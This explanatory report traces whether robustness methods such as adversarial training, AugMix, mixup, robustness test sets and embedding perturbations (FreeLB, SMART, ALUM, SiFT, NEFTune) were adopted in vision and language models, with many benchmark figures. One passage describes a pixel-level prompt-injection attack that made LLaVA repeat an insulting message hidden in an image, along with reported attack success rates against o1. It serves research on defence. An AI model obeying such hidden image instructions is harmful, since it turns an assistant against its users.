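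Whether photographs behave like this is a question for experiments. On ImageNet, the measured losses for a ResNet-50 were large:

| Training | Largest change per pixel (of 255 levels) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 (test only) | 76.0% | 0.05% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Free, *m* = 2 | 2 | 71.2% | 36.3% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Free, *m* = 4 | 2 | 64.4% | 43.4% | Shafahi and colleagues |
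| Single-step, random start | 2 | 60.9% | 43.4% | Wong and colleagues |
| Two-step | 4 | 64.1% | 36.4% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Single-step, random start | 4 | 55.5% | 30.2% | Wong and colleagues |

The 12-point loss from two-step training would have undone years of progress on the benchmark, and no developer competing on ordinary accuracy would have accepted it.

Poor training recipes may explain much of this loss. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained a small ConvNeXt, a more modern network only slightly larger than a ResNet-50, on two-step attacks of up to 4 levels. With random initial weights and light augmentation, it scored 64.2% on clean images and 37.6% under attack. Starting from the weights of a normally trained network raised these scores to 69.1% and 42.2%. Heavier augmentation and six times as much training then raised them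 to 72.7% and 49.5%.

The two scores rose together, so robustness and accuracy are not in strict conflict. We can't infer the size of the remaining gap from this result, because a ConvNeXt also beats a ResNet-50 after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, some gap clearly remained in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' best robust model reached 93.7% on clean images, up from 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' model, while the best ordinary models were close to 100%.

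AdvProp and DeepMind's two-token models raised accuracy on clean images, but neither produced a network that was secure against attack and at its most accurate on clean images at the same time. A developer who wants both still has to accept some loss, though probably less than the early ImageNet results suggested.

### Poor returns from more computing

A high price might be acceptable if larger runs reliably produced robust models. Two studies of CIFAR-10 suggest that they don't.

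Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models with different sizes, losses, numbers of attack steps and amounts of data. They then fitted a curve to the best accuracy under attack at each level of computing:

$$\text{accuracy}=C\times(\text{computing})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise a model from 60% to about 61.4%. Ordinary training improves much faster with compute. However, the models covered only a hundredfold range of compute, and the team couldn't quite reproduce earlier work, getting 59.9% from a recipe with a published score of 63.6%. They also found that accuracy rose more with compute when they added synthetic images, so the curve mostly describes the methods they tried rather than a general law.

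Bartoldson and colleagues paid more attention to data. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and modelled the loss as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow. *E*′ is the loss that remains however large they get, and both *E*′ and *B*′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The fitted curves showed that earlier record-setting models had been too large for their training budgets. By using better proportions, the team matched the old record with 20% less computing. A longer run on 500 million synthetic images then set a new record of 73.7% under attack, about 3 points higher.

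The same curves suggest that scaling is not a practical solution. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. That would take 25,000 high-end GPUs about 3,000 years, just to classify images 32 pixels wide into ten categories. By the team's rule of thumb for language models, it is also about 25 million times the compute used to train the 6.7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama.

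The exact figure is not very reliable, because the team's largest run used a little over 10<sup>21</sup> operations and the forecast extrapolates from there by a factor of several hundred million. It is safer to conclude that this method, on this dataset, requires a huge amount of compute long before it approaches human performance.

Flaws in the test images appear to explain the ceiling near 90%. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 test images that had fooled their best model, and often could not name the right object either. With the help of GPT-4's answers, they judged 727 of the images invalid. In some, the attack had made the object unrecognisable, and in others it had drawn a fairly convincing picture of something else, such as a different animal. If people got all the remaining test images right, their average score would be about 90%. Only three people judged the images,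 but the result suggests that part of the benchmark is impossible and that robust models are closer to human performance than their scores indicate. With the invalid images removed, the best model scored 79.5% and people about 96.5%.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, October 2025), which Bartoldson co-authored, still cited the 2024 work as a reason to regard scaling existing methods as highly inefficient and to look for a new approach.

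Results on ImageNet, including AdvXL's, are more encouraging. Singh and colleagues raised accuracy under attack by nearly 12 points, mostly through a better recipe. The ImageNet attacks could change each pixel only half as much as the CIFAR-10 attacks, so these results don't contradict those on CIFAR-10. They do mean that a laboratory can't use the CIFAR-10 curves to predict how much robustness it would get from adversarial pretraining on billions of photographs.

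Even developers who want robust models may not need adversarial pretraining. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways of fine-tuning pretrained image models to resist attacks and corruptions. Adversarially pretrained models were the best starting point when computing was scarce. With enough computing, ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets did best, and adversarial pretraining gave larger networks only a limited advantage. The largest network tested had only about 90 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about frontier models.

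### Weak demand

Developers may also have had little reason to want this kind of robustness, because ordinary progress was already making models more reliable on difficult images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures with random colour changes, geometric masks, pasted objects, blur and other corruptions, and tested artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. For each model, they measured the share of correctly classified images that it got wrong after the alteration.

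This attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in model size. The two figures overlap because larger models usually get more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, model size accounted for 12.5 points and data for only 0.5. Data quality also mattered. Attacks on the best model, the largest version of Meta's DINOv2, succeeded 10.3% of the time after it was trained on 142 million curated images. Two of Google's SigLIP models did nearly as well but used about 155 times as much data.

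The word "adversarial" in the study's title can mislead, because none of the alterations used gradients to search for the most harmful change. Most of them are closer to distribution shift than to the pixel attacks of Mądry and colleagues. The study shows that a developer worried about masks, blur or unusual styles could get a good deal of protection just by training a larger model. It did not test whether size protects against worst-case changes to pixels, and the researchers call for tests with gradient-based attacks.

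Multimodal models have continued to fail such tests. McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA on attacked images from four captioning and question-answering tests. The ordinary version had an average score of 1.0. A version with a briefly adversarially fine-tuned image encoder scored 20.1, and the version from *Double Visual Defense* scored 61.5.

LLaVA is a small research model, but a commercial model from OpenAI was vulnerable too. McDonald and colleagues cite tests of the vision version of o1, an early reasoning model, on images that attackers had optimised against Google's Bard. The attackers had no access to o1's weights, yet 46% of the attacks succeeded. Letting the model reason for longer reduced this to 39%. InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model from 2025, also gained little from longer reasoning until the team adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder. These results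 show that years of growth in data and model size had not removed the weakness by 2025, though the models are too old to show how the frontier models of late 2026 would perform.

Developers may have left the weakness unfixed because few attackers were exploiting it. An attacker who wants to change individual pixels by tiny amounts needs to control the exact digital image, and needs either the model's weights or a similar model to practise on. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a moderation filter can crop it, cover part of it or add text, and doesn't care whether a person would notice. Zimmerli and colleagues name content moderation and self-driving cars as possible targets of adversarial images, but that doesn't show that such attacks happened. Without counts of the attacks that products faced, the claim that pixel attacks were rare is a reasonable guess.

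Demand for training on adversarial images could also grow, because altered pixels can serve as a prompt injection, a threat that developers of language models already train against in text. In one experiment, McDonald and colleagues placed an insulting message in a picture and altered the pixels to make LLaVA repeat it. Telling the ordinary model to ignore text in the image did not help, and the attack succeeded within 300 steps. The same instruction made the most robust version of the model harder to attack.

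### Which explanations fit the evidence

AdvProp is the most useful case for separating the effect of extra computation from the effect of lost accuracy, because Google ran the extra attack steps to gain accuracy on clean images. Heavy computation alone therefore did not rule out adversarial images when they improved the result the developer cared about. It probably did limit their spread, as Chiang and colleagues said in 2023, because the improvement was small and the same computing could be put to other uses.

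Adversarial training for security takes extra compute and lowers accuracy, and the evidence doesn't show which drawback did more to keep it from becoming standard. Single-step training takes less compute, so if it had been widely adopted after 2020, that would have pointed to compute as the main obstacle. It didn't spread, but it was also unreliable and reduced accuracy on clean images, so its failure fits both explanations.

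Poor returns and weak demand are even harder to separate, because a laboratory would have trained on clean images whether it saw no attackers or thought the defence too weak. Jailbreaks and prompt injections gave developers of language models an obvious reason to act, and OpenAI now trains against prompt injection even though no known method stops every attack. This suggests that weak demand was an important reason developers did not do the same for images. However, adversarial training on text usually takes place in post-training, where it adds far less compute than attacking every image in pretraining would, so compute could still explain part of the difference.

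## Which other robustness methods do large vision models use?

Large vision models use very few other methods that began as robustness research. The main candidates are data augmentations, which avoid the computation needed to search for an attack. Leading image classifiers of the early 2020s used several of them, including two designed partly for robustness. The large image encoders of 2025 mostly kept to cropping, flipping and colour changes. Robustness research influenced those encoders more clearly through its test sets, which developers used to compare training recipes.

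### Five augmentations and their original purposes

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on blends of two images:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> and *x*<sub>j</sub> are two training images, *y*<sub>i</sub> and *y*<sub>j</sub> are their labels written as lists of probabilities, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, the mixed image might show a faint dog over a stronger cat, and its label would be 70% cat and 30% dog. This trains the network to change its answer gradually between examples. Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop networks memorising their training data and to make them less sensitive to adversarial examples.

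In *CutMix* (2019), Yun, Han and colleagues replaced a rectangle of one image with a patch from another and mixed the two labels in proportion to area. If part of a cat covers 40% of a dog photograph, the label becomes 60% dog and 40% cat. The team, mostly at the Korean company Naver, wanted networks to learn from the whole object, not just its most distinctive part, such as a dog's head, so that they would classify and locate objects more accurately. They also tested robustness, but it was not their main goal.

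Random erasing overwrites a rectangle of an image with random pixel values. In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017), Zhong, Zheng and colleagues did this to half the images in their main experiments, with rectangles covering 2% to 40% of the picture. Their motive was mixed, as it was for mixup, because they wanted both to reduce overfitting and to help networks recognise partly hidden objects, which are often rarer in training data than in use.

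RandAugment picks a few operations at random from a list of 14, such as rotating the image or changing its brightness, and applies them all at the same strength. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues introduced it in *RandAugment* (2019) to raise accuracy without the large, separate search that AutoAugment, an earlier Google method, needed. They cut the number of possible policies from about 10<sup>32</sup> to about 100, so a developer can try a handful of settings on the real task. EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.0% on ImageNet with RandAugment, compared with 84.4% with AutoAugment and 84.0% with ordinary augmentation.

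Only AugMix was designed mainly for robustness. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted classifiers to cope with kinds of image damage absent from their training, and to give better estimates of their own uncertainty. The method has three steps:

1. Make three altered copies of an image, passing each through one to three random operations.
2. Average the copies using random weights, then blend the average with the original so that the picture stays recognisable.
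3. Repeat the process to get a second altered version, and penalise the network if its predictions for the original and the two versions disagree.

The training loss is

$$L(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\,p_1;\,p_2)$$

where the *p* terms are the network's predictions for the original and the two altered versions, and λ here sets the weight of the penalty. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions lie from their average, and is zero when they are identical.

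The AugMix team removed from training any operation that resembled the damage in their test images, so the tests measured performance on unfamiliar damage. On a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults, AugMix reduced the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%. Mixup reduced it to 23.5% and adversarial training to 27.2%, while CutMix raised it to 30.3%. Yun and colleagues had reported that CutMix made networks more robust to corrupted images, so its effect probably depends on the network and the type of damage.

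If we classify these methods by their inventors' aims, AugMix is a robustness technique, and mixup and random erasing partly are. CutMix and RandAugment are not, even if they sometimes make a model more robust.

### Supervised classifiers

Meta's ConvNeXt used all of these methods except AugMix. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced the model, adapted a recipe close to those of two earlier vision transformers, DeiT and Microsoft's Swin. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) lists the same four augmentations in an earlier transformer recipe. Mixup and random erasing therefore reached at least the third degree of adoption, which is use in a released leading model. They arguably reached the fourth, since more than one large laboratory used this type of recipe.

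The new recipe raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 78.8% before the team changed the network's design. This gain can't be credited to the augmentations alone, because the team also trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 90, changed the optimiser and added two other forms of regularisation.

Experiments that isolate mixup suggest that it helps more when training is longer. A network that has already seen the same images hundreds of times has more to gain from new blends of them. Zhang and colleagues found that mixup reduced a ResNet-50's ImageNet error by 0.2 percentage points after 90 passes through the data, and by 1.5 points after 200. Yun and colleagues trained for 300 passes and measured a gain of 1.1 points from mixup and 2.3 from CutMix. On the much smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, *OpenMixup* (2022) reports that mixup lowered a small Swin transformer's accuracy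 by 1.6 points after 200 passes but raised it by 2.4 after 600.

The benefits of these methods also overlap. In *Augmentation Pathways Network for Visual Recognition* (2021), adding RandAugment to a ResNet-50 trained with only random crops and flips raised its accuracy from 76.2% to 77.1%. A small ConvNeXt already trained with all four augmentations fell from 82.0% to 81.6% when the researchers added more RandAugment. Chiang and colleagues similarly found that adversarial images helped much less when the recipe already used strong augmentation. The gains from separate experiments therefore can't be added up to estimate the effect of a whole recipe.

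Inconvenience is a less likely reason for AugMix's absence from these recipes, since the popular software library timm offered it alongside the other four, according to *ResNet strikes back* (2021). But AugMix's full loss needs predictions for three versions of every image, and a developer who mainly wanted clean accuracy could use that computation for longer ordinary training. Google and DeepMind researchers helped invent AugMix, so it reached the second degree, tested by a leading laboratory.

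### Image encoders trained on web data

Many of the most capable vision models are encoders, which turn a picture into vectors that other systems use for search, segmentation or answering questions. Some now learn from images paired with web captions, and others from images alone, rather than from ImageNet's category labels. Mixup is awkward with captions because they can't be averaged the way category labels can, although a developer could blend the losses instead.

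Large vision models also see each training image fewer times. The ConvNeXt recipe used each image 300 times. Google DeepMind trained SigLIP 2 on 40 billion examples drawn from 10 billion images, or about four views of each. The largest version of Meta's Perception Encoder processed 86 billion samples from 5.4 billion image-text pairs, or about 16 views of each. Mixup's gains grew with repeated passes, so SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder probably had less to gain from it.

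The two teams disagreed about whether to alter captioned images. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) used the original image whenever the model was learning to match pictures with text. They added altered views only in the last fifth of training, and only for two extra losses that improve how well the encoder captures local detail. They did this to avoid weakening the link between image and caption, since a crop might, for instance, cut out a bicycle that the caption mentions.

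In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) cropped the captioned images heavily. Cropping can remove an object named in the caption, such as a bicycle, and they saw this as useful because the model then has to use the rest of the caption. They also changed brightness and saturation, to help with dark scenes and documents, and flipped images from left to right. These changes barely affected accuracy on ImageNet, which rose from 81.0% to 81.1%, but raised it from 78.4% to 80.8% on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions and settings. Bolya and colleagues used these ordinary augmentations partly for robustness, which shows that a laboratory can pursue robustness with methods that weren't invented for it.

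For encoders that learn from images alone, augmentation is part of the training task. Meta trains its DINO models by having one network, the student, match the output of another, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. The student would learn almost nothing from this comparison without different views of each picture. In *DINOv3* (2025), the student receives two large crops and eight small ones from each picture, while the teacher receives only the large ones. The student has to produce much the same output for a small crop as the teacher does for a large one, so it learns to give similar outputs for a dog's ear and the whole dog.

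The DINOv3 team also hid between 10% and 50% of the patches in some of the student's large crops. This resembles random erasing but comes from work on training models to fill in missing parts of an image. Bolya and colleagues hid patches in a sixteenth of each batch and trained the model to produce the same features as it would from the full images. They describe this as regularisation, and it added only 0.1 points to their average over six tests.

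One part of DINOv3's training, RoPE-box jittering, counts as a method for distribution shift. The model gives each image patch coordinates in a box from −1 to 1, and jittering randomly scales that box by a factor between 0.5 and 2 during training so that the network can't depend on one fixed spacing between patches. The team says it aimed to make the model robust to different resolutions, scales and aspect ratios. This kind of robustness is narrow and has no obvious bearing on blurred photographs or attacks. The team credits jittering with better features only in combination with other design changes.

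Web-DINO, another large encoder trained on images alone, has up to seven billion parameters. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports that it was trained with the exact recipe of the earlier DINOv2. *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) identifies random crops, resized to a standard size, as a core part of that recipe. For DINOv3, *Growing to See* (2026) describes the colour changes in the public version of the recipe for training on ImageNet. These changes include blur and solarisation, which inverts the bright parts of a picture.

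| Model and date | Augmentations | Robustness-derived method | Its stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, January 2022 | Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment, random erasing | Mixup and random erasing, in part | Mixup: less memorisation and less sensitivity to attacks. Random erasing: less overfitting and better recognition of hidden objects | *A ConvNet for the 2020s* |
| SigLIP 2, February 2025 | None for matching images with text; partial views and hidden patches for the extra losses late in training | None | – | Tschannen and colleagues |
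| Perception Encoder, April 2025 | Crops, flips, changes to aspect ratio, brightness and saturation | None | – | Bolya and colleagues |
| Web-DINO, April 2025 | DINOv2's recipe, centred on random resized crops | None | – | *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* |
| DINOv3, August 2025 | Large and small crops; the public ImageNet recipe also has flips, colour changes, greyscale, blur and solarisation | RoPE-box jittering | Robustness to resolution, scale and aspect ratio | *DINOv3* and *Growing to See* |

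The four encoders in the table all date from 2025 and come from only two companies, Google and Meta. They are good evidence that web-scale training could produce leading encoders without AugMix, mixup or random erasing, but weaker evidence about the open multimodal models of 2026, whose developers may have trained their vision components differently.

### Robustness test sets as a guide to training

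Robustness researchers also built tests, which spread more widely than their augmentations. These include ImageNet-A, which contains difficult photographs, ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet categories, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. SigLIP 2 and its predecessor, described in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), both have published scores on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of test photographs. These scores are for the finished models and don't show that the tests affected training.

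Perception Encoder is a clearer case. Bolya and colleagues began with a standard CLIP recipe and made eight changes one after another, keeping the training data and computing budget fixed. After each change, they measured accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on six tests, including ImageNet. The model had no training on the ImageNet categories and classified each picture by matching it to a written description. Each row of percentages below includes all the changes above it.

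| Change to the recipe | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 78.9 | 73.7 | 68.3 | 75.3 |
| Small images first, larger ones later | 78.9 | 72.4 | 69.9 | 75.1 |
| Larger batches | 79.5 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 76.2 |
| New optimiser and higher learning rate | 79.9 | 74.3 | 73.5 | 76.9 |
| Higher final resolution | 80.4 | 75.6 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| New position encoding | 80.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 79.2 |
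| New way of pooling features | 81.0 | 78.4 | 82.9 | 80.1 |
| Data augmentation | 81.1 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Hidden patches | 81.3 | 80.9 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on ImageNet and by 14.5 points on ImageNet-A. Most of the improvement came from general engineering. Ending training with larger images produced the largest single gain on ImageNet-A, 5.7 points. Data augmentation accounted for only 0.7 of the 5.6 points added to the six-test average.

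The robustness tests may have persuaded the team to keep data augmentation, which added only 0.1 points on ImageNet but 2.4 on ObjectNet. This is an inference, because Bolya and colleagues say that they tuned the recipe to maximise performance, but not which changes they would have rejected without the extra tests. The other changes mostly raised ImageNet accuracy by enough to justify keeping them, apart from the use of small images early in training, which the team adopted to save computation.

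The DINOv3 team compared training data using both ImageNet and ObjectNet. They trained trial models on four selections of images for a fifth of the full schedule. Selecting images that resembled existing datasets gave 86.7% on ImageNet and 70.7% on ObjectNet. A method that balanced the variety of images scored lower on ImageNet, at 85.4%, but higher on ObjectNet, at 72.3%. The final mixture combined both approaches and scored highest on both tests, at 87.2% and 72.8%.

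Using a robustness test differs from adopting a robustness method because the test does not change the model's weights. Developers can raise the score with any change that works, including a larger batch, a sharper image or an augmentation designed for ordinary accuracy. The improvement in Perception Encoder is therefore not evidence that robustness training methods improve capability. It does suggest that robustness research affected the model by giving its developers a reason to value something that ImageNet accuracy barely reflected.

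A test also becomes less informative once developers have used it to choose a recipe. Perception Encoder's final score of 92.6% on ImageNet-A partly reflects choices made using that test, so it may overstate how well the model handles difficult photographs in general. Scores can also mislead when training includes the same kinds of damage as the test. Hendrycks and colleagues kept blur out of AugMix's training because their test images contained it, whereas the public DINOv3 recipe includes blur. A model trained with that recipe could score well on blurred images without handling unfamiliar kinds of damage any better.

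## Were adversarial perturbations of embeddings or weights adopted?

Microsoft used adversarial perturbations of embeddings to fine-tune DeBERTa, a language model that topped a major benchmark in January 2021. There is little evidence that developers did the same with the large generative models that followed. Some researchers tried random noise on those models instead of adversarial noise, and others perturbed the weights. Both methods did well in academic tests, but there is little evidence that a leading laboratory used either in a flagship language model.

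### Why language researchers perturbed embeddings

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different, because a language model receives text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, with nothing in between them. The attacker could swap whole words instead, but that might change the right answer. In a film review, replacing "good" with "great" preserves the verdict, but replacing "not bad" with "bad" reverses it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, considered it unclear how to make such swaps safely without people to check the results.

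The first layer of a language model replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers or more. Unlike a token, a vector can change by any amount, so researchers could reuse the mathematics of pixel attacks and add the perturbation δ to the embeddings. A limit on the size of δ keeps each vector close to that of the original token, so the right answer should stay the same.

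Most of the perturbed vectors correspond to no word, so an attacker could not type them. Zhu and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and Microsoft, accepted this because they wanted higher accuracy on ordinary text, not security. They knew that adversarial training had lowered accuracy on clean images, by as much as 15 points on ImageNet, but several earlier studies of language models had found improvements. Embedding perturbations came directly from robustness research, so any gain in accuracy on ordinary text would be capability spillover.

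### One update of FreeLB

Zhu and colleagues used FreeLB to fine-tune BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learns by filling in missing words, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design trained on about ten times as much text. Each update uses *K* passes through the network:

1. Look up the embeddings *X* for a batch of text and add a small random perturbation δ.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards. The backward pass gives one gradient for the weights and another for δ.
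3. Store the weight gradient, divided by *K*. Then move δ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink it if it has grown longer than ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been *K* passes, then update the weights once with the sum of the stored gradients.

The model therefore trains on the average loss over a series of increasingly harmful perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)\Big]$$

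Here *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the network, *y* the right answer and δ<sub>t</sub> the perturbation after *t* steps. Like Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training on images, FreeLB gets its weight gradients from the same passes that compute the attack. Free training changes the weights after every pass, so each perturbation is slightly out of date by the time the network trains on it. FreeLB avoids this by updating the weights only after the last step. An update takes about *K* times as much computation as an ordinary one, or about three times as much in the experiments with *K* = 3.

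Dropout switches off a random selection of units, and if that selection changes between passes, each step of the attack targets a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues kept the selection fixed within an update, much as Herrmann and colleagues later did for images. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-large scored 85.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.1% with FreeLB and changing selections, and 88.1% with FreeLB and a fixed selection. These are medians of five runs, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the one-point gain from fixing the selection could easily be chance.

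RTE is one of nine tasks in GLUE, then a standard benchmark of language understanding. On GLUE's hidden test set, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. Both RoBERTa-large scores came from groups of models whose answers were combined by voting.

FreeLB also made the models less sensitive to small changes in their embeddings. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, the most damaging small perturbation raised the loss less than a quarter as much after FreeLB as after ordinary fine-tuning. This measurement doesn't cover attacks that swap words, which can move an embedding much further than these perturbations.

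### SMART and adversarial pretraining

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, took a different approach at Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology. They kept the ordinary loss on clean text and added a penalty:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\; \ell_s\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the embedded text of one of *n* examples, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and ℓ<sub>s</sub> measures how much two predictions differ. The penalty is large when a tiny change to the embeddings can alter the prediction a lot, whether or not the prediction was correct. AugMix has a similar penalty for images, but it uses random alterations, whereas SMART searches for the most disruptive one.

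SMART's second, non-adversarial part discourages each update from moving the model's predictions far from those it would make with a running average of its recent weights. Both parts address the same problem, which is that a large pretrained model can easily memorise a small set of task examples.

Jiang and colleagues tested each part separately on BERT-base:

| Fine-tuning method | MNLI (393,000 training examples) | RTE (2,500 training examples) |
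|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial part only | 85.4% | 71.2% |
| Non-adversarial part only | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| Both parts | 85.6% | 71.2% |

MNLI is a larger task than RTE, but it also tests whether one sentence follows from another. The adversarial part produced most of the gain on MNLI, but that gain was only about one point. On RTE, the gain was nearly eight points, and the non-adversarial part achieved almost all of it alone. The study's most impressive result is therefore weak evidence for adversarial perturbation in particular, since almost any method that kept BERT from overfitting RTE's 2,500 examples might have helped.

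Jiang and colleagues also combined SMART with multi-task training, extra data and, for some tasks, voting between models. This system scored 89.9 on GLUE in December 2019, just above the 89.7 scored by T5, a Google model with about 30 times as many parameters. A single RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned with SMART scored 88.4.

FreeLB and SMART are both fine-tuning methods, and fine-tuning used far less computation than pretraining. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the perturbations into pretraining with a method called ALUM. They pretrained BERT-base for 500,000 ordinary steps and then for 500,000 adversarial steps, each with a penalty like SMART's and a single attack step. Each adversarial step needed two extra forward passes and one extra backward pass.

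Unlike many other studies, the ALUM study controlled for training time. Liu and colleagues trained a second BERT without attacks for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long as the adversarial run. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the standard BERT scored 88.5, the one with longer training 89.6, and the ALUM model 90.8. On MNLI the scores were 84.5%, 85.0% and 85.8%. So adversarial pretraining improved scores more than spending about the same time on extra standard pretraining, at least for a model of this size trained on Wikipedia.

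The result was similar for RoBERTa-large. Another 100,000 steps of ordinary pretraining barely changed its MNLI accuracy, from 90.2% to 90.3%, but the same number of ALUM steps raised it to 90.9%. Although ALUM perturbs embeddings rather than text, it also raised accuracy from 49.7% to 57.0% on ANLI, which consists of examples that people wrote to fool language models.

### DeBERTa, the clearest case of adoption

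Microsoft researchers who had worked on SMART and ALUM then built a leading model, DeBERTa (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020). DeBERTa mainly changed how the network represents word positions, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers also introduced scale-invariant fine-tuning, or SiFT, because perturbing embeddings can make the training of large models unstable. Word vectors differ in length, and the differences grow with model size, so a perturbation of fixed size can be large for one word and trivial for another. SiFT rescales the vectors to a common range before perturbing them.

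The 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa, fine-tuned with SiFT, scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. It was the first single model to beat the benchmark's human baseline of 89.8. T5, with 11 billion parameters, had scored 89.3. An ensemble of DeBERTa models scored 90.3 and took first place on the leaderboard.

Pengcheng He and colleagues didn't report a SuperGLUE score for the same model without SiFT. On GLUE's development set, SiFT raised the average from 91.17 to 91.93. If the effect on SuperGLUE was about as large, the single model would have scored roughly 89.1 without SiFT, slightly below both the human baseline and T5. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that a small gain from adversarial training may have lifted DeBERTa above the human baseline, a widely noticed result. DeBERTa's efficiency compared with T5 came mostly from other changes.

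The gains from all four methods were modest on the larger tests:

| Method | Model | Test | Without perturbation | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | BERT-base | GLUE, test set | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| FreeLB | RoBERTa-large | GLUE, test set | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| SMART | BERT-base | MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| SMART | RoBERTa-large | MNLI | 90.2 | 91.1 |
| ALUM | BERT-base | MNLI | 85.0 (equal training time) | 85.8 |
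| ALUM | RoBERTa-large | MNLI | 90.3 (equal extra steps) | 90.9 |
| SiFT | DeBERTa, 1.5 billion parameters | GLUE, development set | 91.2 | 91.9 |

The SMART rows include its non-adversarial part. FreeLB, SMART and ALUM belong at the second degree of adoption, tested by a leading laboratory. SiFT comes close to the third, use in a released leading model. But He and colleagues used SiFT in the fine-tuning that produced DeBERTa's record scores, and the weights they released were the pretrained ones, which had no adversarial training. Still, Microsoft chose the method to improve ordinary accuracy in a model that led its field, so DeBERTa is direct evidence of a small spillover, much as AdvProp is for images.

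### Generative models and random noise

In 2021, a developer typically fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT or DeBERTa for each task. Embedding perturbations suited this arrangement because many tasks had only a few thousand labelled examples. With large generative models, a single model could instead attempt many tasks from written instructions, and developers could improve it by adding parameters and data. T5 had already come within 0.2 points of SMART's best system without any adversarial perturbation. Tripling the computation for each update also became harder to justify as models grew. These are plausible reasons for the method's decline, but no developer seems to have published a comparison that led it to drop the method.

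Overfitting reappeared in 2023 in a new form. Researchers were fine-tuning open generative models on sets of perhaps 50,000 instructions and answers, and the models tended to copy the style and wording of those answers. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to the embeddings during this stage:

$$X' = X+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,u$$

*L* is the number of tokens, *d* is the number of values in each embedding, and *u* contains a random number between −1 and 1 for each of the *Ld* values. The square of such a number averages 1/3, so *u* has a length of about √(*Ld*/3) and the added noise has a length of about α/√3. With α = 5, the noise for the whole text has a length of about 2.9, regardless of the number of tokens.

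NEFTune derives directly from adversarial training. Tom Goldstein co-wrote both NEFTune and FreeLB, and NEFTune takes its scaling rule from FreeLB. But NEFTune drops the search for a harmful direction, which made FreeLB adversarial and computationally demanding. It adds random noise instead, which takes almost no computation.

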